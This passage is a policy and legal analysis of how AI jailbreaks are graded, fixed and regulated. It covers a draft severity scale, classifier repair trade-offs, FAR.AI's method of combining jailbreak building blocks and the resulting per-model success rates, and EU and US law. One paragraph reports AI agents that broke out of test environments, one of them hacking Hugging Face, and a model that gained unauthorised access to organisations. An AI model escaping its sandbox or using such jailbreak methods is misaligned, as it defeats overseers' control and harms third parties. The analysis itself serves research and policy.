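A clearinghouse would need a way to decide which reports are urgent. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

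The grader scores a jailbreak on four criteria, including capability gain and breadth. Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools and information already available. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 for capability gain if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, and its misuse would have severe consequences. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth.

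The other two criteria concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill a person needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public technique gets the highest score, and a technique gets 0 if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

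The grader scores capability gain first. If the score is 0, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the grader adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, which the developer may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it, including that nobody can block the jailbreak soon or that it has already produced a critical new vulnerability in widely used software.

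Treating the calculated level as a minimum is a sensible protection against the marking-down Gleave complains of, but an incomplete one, because the developer still assigns the four scores. Scoring capability gain in particular takes judgement, and a developer that wants a low level can get it by scoring capability gain at 0.

Adding the scores is more questionable, because risk usually behaves more like a product. A technique that is very easy to use but gives an attacker almost nothing is still almost harmless. With addition, though, a well-known, easy technique with a tiny capability gain can score as high as a powerful one that only one laboratory knows. Scoring discoverability can also give researchers a reason to publicize a jailbreak, because posting it on social media raises its score and may get a faster response, whereas reporting it quietly helps to keep the score down.

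Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Its author, a security practitioner, objects that CVSS scores ignore where the software is running and whether anyone is attacking it. The CJS criteria leave out similar information, although the same jailbreak is much more serious in a model that can change a company's live systems on its own than in a customer-service chatbot.

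Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it grades, and suggests moving it to an independent standards body. The author prefers a rival scoring project at OWASP, a security non-profit, and discloses being a founding member of that project. So far the work has stayed with the industry. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed its own rating system, which grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of the four CJS criteria.

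### Measuring severity against the tools attackers already have

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. If someone jailbroke a model into doing the same thing today, the capability gain would be 0 and the finding would be CJS-0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it.

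The December 2021 case also shows why the scale needs its rule for raising levels. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, and also 0 for discoverability if whoever discovered the technique kept it confidential. Its total might then be modest, even though Log4Shell was one of the worst software flaws in years. Anthropic's rule would let the grader raise the level because Log4Shell was a critical new vulnerability in widely deployed software.

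There is a good case for measuring severity this way, because a jailbreak adds to the danger only if it lets attackers do something they could not do otherwise, or do it much more easily. If a developer ranked findings by how alarming the answer looked, its engineers would spend time blocking output that a free scanner provides, which would also hamper defenders. The method also matches how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and regards finding easier ones as low-risk.

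But the comparison includes other companies' AI models. Suppose five developers each have an open jailbreak that unlocks the same ability. Each can truthfully say that attackers gain nothing from its model that they could not get from the other four, so each scores its own jailbreak at 0 and none of them fixes it. Graders could avoid this outcome by comparing a jailbroken model only with what rival models do for ordinary users without a jailbreak. A binding rule would need to state this limit explicitly.

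An unfixed jailbreak's grade also falls as competitors release better models, so if the developer is slow, the jailbreak may no longer officially count as a problem. A regulator could deal with this by keeping the grade assigned on the day the report arrives.

The criterion is also open to challenge because it gives most weight to whether a jailbreak helps people who already know how to hack. A jailbreak that let thousands of beginners do what a competent professional can already do with free tools might score low, even though it could greatly increase the number of attacks. Anthropic is probably right that the most damaging attacks need expert-level work, but ransomware can harm a hospital whether or not the attacker is an expert.

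According to Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, so the finding would score 0 for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. The scale turns the argument that Anthropic made to officials in June into a general rule. The case looks less trivial under another of the company's classifications, which lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", a category that Anthropic expects to block on Fable 5. In one instance, the bypass had produced code demonstrating an exploit. Output can belong to a forbidden category without adding danger, and officials who focus on the category will find a score of 0 hard to accept.

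### Repairing a classifier

A developer that decides to act on a report can usually change the classifier that guards the model rather than the model itself. A typical classifier scores each exchange for how harmful it appears and blocks anything above a cut-off. Engineers can retrain it on examples of the new jailbreak, mixed with harmless requests that look similar, so that it learns to score the jailbreak higher. They can also lower the cut-off, which blocks more harmless requests as well as more jailbreaks, including ones nobody has reported yet.

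Anthropic has done both with Fable 5. Before the launch, it set a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate users. After Amazon's report, it trained the new classifier, which blocks additional harmless requests.

A classifier with a low error rate can still block many legitimate requests, because nearly all requests are legitimate. In a hypothetical example, a coding service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, or about 10,000. Engineers then widen the margin, so that the classifier catches 99 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of the others, or about 30,000. For each additional harmful request it stops, the wider margin blocks more than 2,000 additional legitimate ones.

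Whether that is worth it depends on what the nine extra harmful requests would have done. Most people would accept it to prevent help with an attack on a power grid. It seems not to be worth it if the requests were for vulnerabilities that any model can find, particularly as many of the blocked users will be repairing their own software.

Requests blocked by the June repair's new classifier go to Opus 4.8 instead, which makes the blocks less disruptive for Fable 5's users. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could do everything in Amazon's report, so attackers can still get that help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards step in. This is consistent with Anthropic's policy of guarding only what is special about Fable 5. It also means that the repair did more to satisfy the government than to stop attackers from getting help.

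Amazon's technique still gets past the new classifier in under 1% of cases, and Anthropic says the model may then give information too vague to help an attacker. The vagueness matters because attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts produced useful answers, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. In practice attempts are not independent, and the developer's monitoring staff can notice an account that triggers the classifier dozens of times.

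Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified Anthropic's figure of over 99% blocked, which Anthropic's own announcement does not claim.

The figure also applies to only one technique. An attacker who finds it blocked will change the wording, combine it with another trick or split the task into smaller requests, and a classifier trained on the original may not recognise the result. Fixing the whole class of jailbreaks would mean blocking every variation that exploits the same weakness, including those nobody has written yet. A developer can estimate how close it is to doing so by generating new variations, keeping them out of the training data and counting how many get through. Anthropic has published no such count for the June fix.

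In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. Developers can still do a lot to make jailbreaks rarer and harder to carry out, and they differ greatly in how much they have done.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues measured those differences for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's published ranking. They believed that developers quickly patch the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak but leave the underlying method usable. So they collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. There are more than a hundred million valid combinations.

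The team tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 assembled by an experienced tester. The harmful requests came from two sets of 180, one highly technical and one more general, spread evenly over five areas of harm (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened them in stages. A combination that worked on at least half of 8 requests in one area was tried on 24 new ones. If it worked on at least half of those, the team ran it on all 72 requests in that area, and called it a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

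| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-built combinations | Estimated average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and almost half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyber alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding one for Grok at $24. The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are statistical lower bounds, because the team found no such jailbreaks from which to calculate an average. All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend.

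An AI model judged the answers, and the team checked its verdicts against human labels on 600 examples. The model labeled 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the counts are probably too low. At these average error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69% and fall below the threshold. Such errors could hide a few jailbreaks of the stronger models, but they cannot explain a gap of several hundred.

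The exclusions matter more for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's answers, which they consider particularly effective against well-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did make GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

The results are also weak evidence of whether Anthropic's June repair worked. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after the new classifier was in place, and has no earlier result to compare with it. It found no universal jailbreaks in Opus 4.8 either. FAR.AI would probably not have counted Amazon's finding, because it looked for techniques that work across a whole area of harm and tried to exclude requests with an ordinary defensive use.

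Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is reasonable, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the answers were accurate or would really help an attacker. But they counted a jailbreak only if it produced specific, usable instructions for at least three quarters of the requests in an area, so it is hard to dismiss all 231 as minor. FAR.AI also has an interest, since it tests models before release for OpenAI, one of the two companies with the best results. It gave developers an unredacted copy before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards.

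Effort seems to explain why some developers' models resist jailbreaks better than others. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and developers of the weaker models could adopt methods that competitors have already described in public. The talk by Davies supports this, since scores on general ability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. A developer therefore cannot expect a model to be safer because it is more capable.

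### What "fixed" could mean in a rule

The simplest definition of a fix is that the reported technique no longer works. A regulator could check this by rerunning the original prompts, perhaps a few hundred times, and Anthropic's 99% would pass almost any such test. The developer would also know exactly what to do. But it could comply by training its classifier to recognise one wording, and an attacker might find another in an afternoon. This definition suits a narrow jailbreak with a low severity score, where a regulator mainly wants proof that someone dealt with the report.

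A rule could instead require the model's failure rate on a standard test to stay below some limit. That would reward developers for fixing whole classes of jailbreak, but the rate depends heavily on the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5, while *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) confirmed jailbreaks on 5.0% of 7,826 harmful requests to the same model. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI required one fixed technique to work on most requests in an area, whereas the second test counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeded. The second test also used attacks that adapt to the model's answers and covered ten categories of harm.

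So a legal limit of, say, 1% would be meaningless unless it specified the requests, the attacks, the number of attempts and who judges the answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is an attempt at a shared procedure. It runs the same harmful prompts with and without a jailbreak across eleven categories of harm, and checks its automated judges against human ones. The first version covers only single-message attacks on eight open-weight systems, so a regulator would have to extend it before applying it to a hosted model such as Fable 5.

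Any failure-rate rule would also have to require the tester to keep some of the attacks secret, because developers would otherwise train their classifiers on the test. It would need to limit how many legitimate requests a model blocks too, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, proposed by Timm and colleagues, would require a model to resist well-known and easily found jailbreaks using defences that competitors already run. It sets no universal percentage. A court or regulator could apply it without demanding the impossible, and it would become stricter as the best developers improved. However, because the standard depends on industry practice, no leading developer would be in breach if they all neglected the same class of jailbreak.

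The third possibility is a deadline for responding, which would at least stop developers from setting their own. Anthropic has promised something like this for the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It will begin deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But Anthropic confirms the severity itself, so it also decides when the response has to begin. A binding deadline would have to run from when the developer receives the report.

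The other problem is how long the deadline should be. Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes in June, and the company announced its retrained classifier eighteen days later. A rule could allow hours or days for a crude temporary measure, such as blocking a whole type of request, and weeks for a classifier that interferes less with legitimate work.

The US government's experience with software is a reason to be wary of setting shorter deadlines for jailbreaks with higher CJS levels. For years, federal agencies had to repair software flaws by dates that depended mainly on CVSS scores. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that system with one that also considers whether attackers are using a flaw and whether they can reach the affected machines, according to Resilient Cyber. Deadlines based on a severity score would also give developers another reason to grade their own jailbreaks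 leniently, so someone else would have to grade them or at least hear appeals.

The most workable rule would probably combine these ideas. It would start the deadline when the developer receives a report, require a quick temporary measure for serious findings, and later test the fix on variations of the jailbreak that the developer has not seen. It would also limit how many legitimate requests the fix may block. The rule would still have to cover jailbreaks that, according to Anthropic's draft, have no near-term mitigation because they exploit something fundamental in what the model can do. A deadline would not produce a fix for these, so the regulator would have to decide whether to leave the model available with a known vulnerability, restrict it to approved users or order it offline.

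## Regulations that require developers to keep safeguards effective

The EU, California and New York have passed laws on how developers of frontier models must manage serious risks, and another EU law covers security flaws in software and devices. None of these laws sets a fixed deadline for fixing a jailbreak. The time allowed depends on broader wording, such as a duty to "mitigate" risks, and in California and New York it depends largely on what the developer itself has promised.

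### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties on safeguards are in Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces alongside the Act's definitions. They apply to providers (in practice, developers) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

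Two of the duties apply directly to jailbreaks and intruders. A provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks from the use of its model. Because this duty covers possible risks, a regulator can act before anyone is harmed. The provider must also "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the infrastructure it runs on.

Neither duty requires a perfect result. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, so the discovery of a jailbreak does not prove that the developer breached either duty. But careful paperwork is not enough, because a developer that thoroughly assessed a serious jailbreak and then did nothing about it would not have mitigated the risk.

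Much depends on the definition of systemic risk, which the Act limits to risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The Code interprets these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, Anthropic's argument in June that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report would carry legal weight in Europe, because a risk that a small, cheap model also poses is hardly specific to the most advanced models. A universal jailbreak that let anyone use Mythos's ability to chain vulnerabilities into a complete attack would much more clearly pose a systemic risk.

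The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as safety components in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left Article 55 unchanged. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fable 5 is too recent to qualify for this extension.

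The Digital Omnibus also created something close to an explicit duty to fix jailbreaks, but only for AI systems that can produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. If such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, a company may not sell the system without reasonable safeguards to prevent it and "to correct observed or reported misuse". The explanatory text adds that this includes cases where users have got around the safeguards. Article 55 is less specific. A developer could argue from this difference that legislators chose not to require fixes for other kinds of jailbreak, but the argument is weak because Article 55 is older and its wording has to cover every kind of systemic risk.

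### What the Code of Practice adds

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns Article 55's two general duties into a long list of specific ones. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts it as a way to comply with the Act. Developers that do not sign must still comply and must show the Commission an adequate alternative. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign, while xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

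Signatories must assess risks "continuously", before and after release, and adjust their safeguards based on what they find. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example. When a signatory decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must leave a margin in case someone circumvents its safeguards.

A serious jailbreak can also trigger a wider review. Each signatory has a safety framework, a document setting out how it assesses and reduces risks. The signatory must reassess the framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework. One listed example is safeguards that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". After the review, the signatory must make any needed updates to the framework "without undue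 delay", but the Code sets no deadline for repairing the classifier.

If the risks are no longer acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again before proceeding. Where necessary, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model. US officials asked something similar of Anthropic on 12 June, but here the company applies the test itself, using criteria it has written and justified. Anthropic considered the June bypass minor, so by its own assessment it had no reason to withdraw Fable 5. The Commission can challenge such an assessment, but it would have to show that the criteria were inadequate or that the company misapplied them.

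The Code's security commitment covers unauthorised access and theft of model weights. Each signatory must name the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including insiders, and adopt protections that match. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. But many companies process customer data with such models, and other laws would have to protect that data.

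One provision could help the researchers who, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, have complained about secrecy. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. A signatory normally cannot delay an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The secrecy terms of Anthropic's weapons bounty look inconsistent with this rule, but the rule protects evaluators whom the company has selected under published criteria, and bounty participants may not qualify.

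Samwald and colleagues write that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act, and the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

### How the Commission can enforce the Act

Article 55 already applied to Fable 5 when Amazon's researchers found their bypass in June, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, examine models and impose fines, mostly through its AI Office. Developers have a general duty to cooperate under the European Commission's *Article 53*.

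The Commission can require much deeper access than most outside testers get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets it request source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners are testing. An official who doubted a company's claim to have fixed a jailbreak could therefore try new variations without the company collecting them as training data.

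Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission could therefore demand a repair directly, which the US order of 12 June did not do.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. A developer that had looked for jailbreaks competently and did not know about a particular one would have a reasonable defence, but negligence would be much harder to deny if a researcher had already reported the jailbreak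 to the developer.

Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market. It needs only *prima facie* evidence, which suggests a breach at first sight. The 21-day minimum applies to fines, so an emergency order could come much sooner. But the Commission would still have to identify a breach of the Act, and no comparable breach has been publicly identified in the American case.

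The first investigations are likely to concern AI agents that escaped from tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient. An OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

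The Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that it could open them in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers quoted in the coverage doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

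A developer that left a jailbreak unfixed on a public product could not use this exemption, because the model would already be on the market. The outcome will matter more for models that a developer is still testing or uses only internally.

### Frameworks that become binding in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its own framework for managing catastrophic risk (quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). As enacted, the statute applies this duty to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

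The framework must cover, among other subjects, the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the company will then apply, how it will protect unreleased weights and how it will respond to serious incidents. California's SB 53 does not set a standard for how well the safeguards must work. But because a company must comply with its framework, a target it sets for itself there can become a legal requirement.

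Many developers had such frameworks before the law existed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models, and nine gave conditions for halting deployment. California's attorney general can now seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that ignore their frameworks.

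If a company promises in its framework to block any universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 30 days of confirming it, and the jailbreak still works on day 31, the company has violated the statute, even though legislators did not choose the deadline. The attorney general would have to prove only what the company promised, when it confirmed the jailbreak and that the jailbreak still worked after the deadline. The attorney general would not have to show that 30 days was reasonable or that anyone was in danger. A case under Article 55 would be harder to prove because the Commission would have to establish that the risk was systemic and the response inadequate.

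Real frameworks are seldom so exact. In OpenAI's, as METR quotes it, the company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. This leaves unclear whether keeping a model online counts as deploying it if somebody finds a jailbreak months after release. The company could argue that it met the condition on launch day. Anthropic's policy at the end of 2025 was more useful here because, for models that needed its stricter safeguards, it called for the company to find and repair jailbreaks promptly enough that they would not meaningfully help anyone cause a catastrophe. A court dispute over that promise would depend on what "promptly enough" meant, and experts for each side would disagree.

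Anthropic has since replaced that version. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The developer must still follow whichever version is in force, so it cannot excuse an earlier delay by revising the commitment later. It can make future commitments vaguer, however, and the law gives it an incentive to do so because precise commitments are much easier to break.

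The duty to comply is also limited to the framework. Anthropic promised emergency measures for the worst jailbreaks when it published its draft severity scale, and it promised in an announcement to notify the US government. Neither promise is enforceable under this part of SB 53 unless Anthropic has written it into the framework. The statute separately bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which could cover a promise the company never meant to keep.

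SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, which matters for a case like Fable 5's. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways. These include giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, and carrying out a cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That wording would not cover a cyberattack in which a criminal used a jailbroken model for advice and directed each step. Developers may cover such attacks in their frameworks anyway, but it is unclear whether California could penalise a company for breaking a promise that the statute did not require it to make.

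The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state could then have challenged a company's safeguards even if the company had followed its own plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law, requiring developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Under the agreed amendments, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

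Federal law could still displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and some members of Congress have tried to override them by statute. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so both acts remain law unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

Even if the American laws survive, their penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets California's revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's maximum is at least 3% of annual revenue for every company. The American laws may still have some effect, because a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would be bad publicity and useful evidence for anyone suing it.

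### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers jailbreaks

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to imposing a general duty to patch. Manufacturers of "products with digital elements" must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", including by issuing security updates. The duty lasts for the product's support period, normally at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities since September 2026, but the duty to repair them starts on 11 December 2027.

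It is unclear whether a hosted AI model counts as a product under the Act. The Act covers hardware and software that a company places on the market, along with any "remote data processing" that the product needs for one of its functions and that the manufacturer designed or is responsible for. Someone who uses a model through a website receives no software product in the ordinary sense, and the Act generally leaves standalone online services to other laws.

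The answer changes if the developer also supplies an app. For example, customers install Anthropic's coding tool on their own computers, but it can do almost nothing without the model on Anthropic's servers. The model then appears to count as remote processing for a product, and Anthropic is responsible for both. If another company builds the app and buys access to the model, that company is the manufacturer, and the model probably falls outside its product because somebody else designed it. The Act could therefore cover a jailbreak for people who use the developer's own app but not for anyone else who uses the same model.

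If the Cyber Resilience Act does cover the model, its definition of a vulnerability, read literally, includes jailbreaks. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include actions that could harm people other than the product's users. A jailbreak exploits a weakness in the model and may help an attacker harm others. The AI Act gives this reading some support because its cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems cover inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The Digital Omnibus confirms that, where the two Acts' requirements overlap, a high-risk system can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements.

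But the repair duty applies "in relation to the risks posed *to*" products, and most jailbreaks do not endanger the product. When a user tricks Fable 5 into writing an exploit, the danger is to the owner of whatever system the user attacks next, while Anthropic's servers keep running and no customer loses data. Treating this as a vulnerability would extend a law about insecure products to cover harmful uses of secure ones.

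The Act is probably best read to mean that an ordinary jailbreak is not a vulnerability but that some closely related attacks are. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. If those instructions make the agent send its user's private files to the attacker, the flaw has compromised the user's own security, which the Act is plainly meant to protect. No court has had to make this distinction because the repair duty has not yet taken effect.

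### A universal jailbreak left open for 60 days

A hypothetical large American developer released a hosted frontier model in 2026 and signed the EU Code. On 1 October 2026, a researcher sends it a working universal jailbreak, which the company confirms that week. The jailbreak still works on 30 November, and nobody is known to have used it to hurt anyone.

The developer's most serious legal problem is Article 55. It requires developers to mitigate possible risks, so the absence of harm is no defence, and the developer knew about the jailbreak throughout. If the jailbreak unlocks abilities that only the best models have, and the developer did nothing for 60 days, it is very likely in breach. It has also broken its commitments under the Code to keep its safeguards robust and to respond when they weaken.

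The developer would have a much better case if, for example, it had temporarily tightened its classifier in the first week, watched for accounts using the technique, and spent the remaining weeks on a repair that blocked fewer legitimate requests. It could then say that it had mitigated the risk even though the jailbreak still sometimes worked. The Commission would probably compare it with its competitors, because under the Code adequate safeguards will often have to match at least "the state of the art". FAR.AI's tests would count against a developer with weak defences, since they suggest that rivals had already blocked attacks of this kind.

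Under SB 53, whether a developer violates the law by leaving a known jailbreak unfixed depends on what its framework promises. A developer that promised a repair within 30 days is in breach if it misses that deadline. One that promised to act "promptly" may be in breach if the jailbreak concerns biological or chemical weapons and the company has no explanation for the delay. A developer whose framework only describes how it tests models before release has probably broken no promise, and the statute may not have required it to make one about jailbreaks that help human hackers.

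The developer is not breaching the RAISE Act or the Cyber Resilience Act's repair duty, because neither applies yet. If the jailbreak is still unfixed in January 2027, New York can ask much the same questions as California. After December 2027, 60 days of inaction would be very hard to reconcile with the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to repair vulnerabilities "without delay", but only if a court accepted that the model was part of a product and that the jailbreak was a vulnerability.

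The Commission might never learn of the breach, since there was no harm to draw attention to it. If the researcher was one of the company's chosen external evaluators, they could normally publish once the Code's 30 business days ran out in mid-November. But a universal jailbreak that still works is a strong case for the exception that allows a longer delay, so the company could use its own failure to fix the jailbreak as a reason to delay publication.

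## Liability for leaving a known jailbreak unfixed

As of early December 2026, no reported court decision has held an AI developer liable for leaving a known jailbreak unfixed. The closest lawsuits concern suicides and murders that followed chatbot conversations, and judges have mostly decided only whether those cases may continue. Predictions about a jailbreak case therefore rest largely on older rulings about barges, car keys and unpatched routers.

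Suppose that a criminal uses the 60-day-old universal jailbreak from the hypothetical above, in its seventh week, to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient suffers lasting injury because doctors cannot see her records, and both she and the hospital want compensation.

### Negligence and other people's crimes

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty by acting unreasonably, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. In many American states, strangers cannot recover purely financial losses for negligence. This rule does not affect the patient, because she has a physical injury, but the hospital may struggle to recover its lost income.

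People ordinarily have no duty to protect strangers from somebody else's crime. An exception applies when their own conduct creates or increases the risk, but courts have disagreed for decades about how far it extends. When a driver leaves the keys in an unlocked car and a thief steals it and runs someone over, some judges hold only the thief responsible, while others let a jury decide whether the driver should have expected the theft.

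A developer fits the exception reasonably well because it built the model and keeps it running. The best-known ruling on a chatbot developer's duty is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on the app Character.AI. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida let the negligence claim proceed. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) reports her reasoning that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app. At that stage she had to assume the mother's allegations were true. *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?* (Rinkerman, 2026) notes that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review her reasoning.

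Unlike the boy in *Garcia*, who used the app himself, the hospital's patient has no connection with the developer. Three lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are closer to her case. In one of them, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker for a developer that has received a working jailbreak, because it knows the method of attack, though it still does not know who will attack or whom. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a report about a hacking jailbreak makes hacking very foreseeable.

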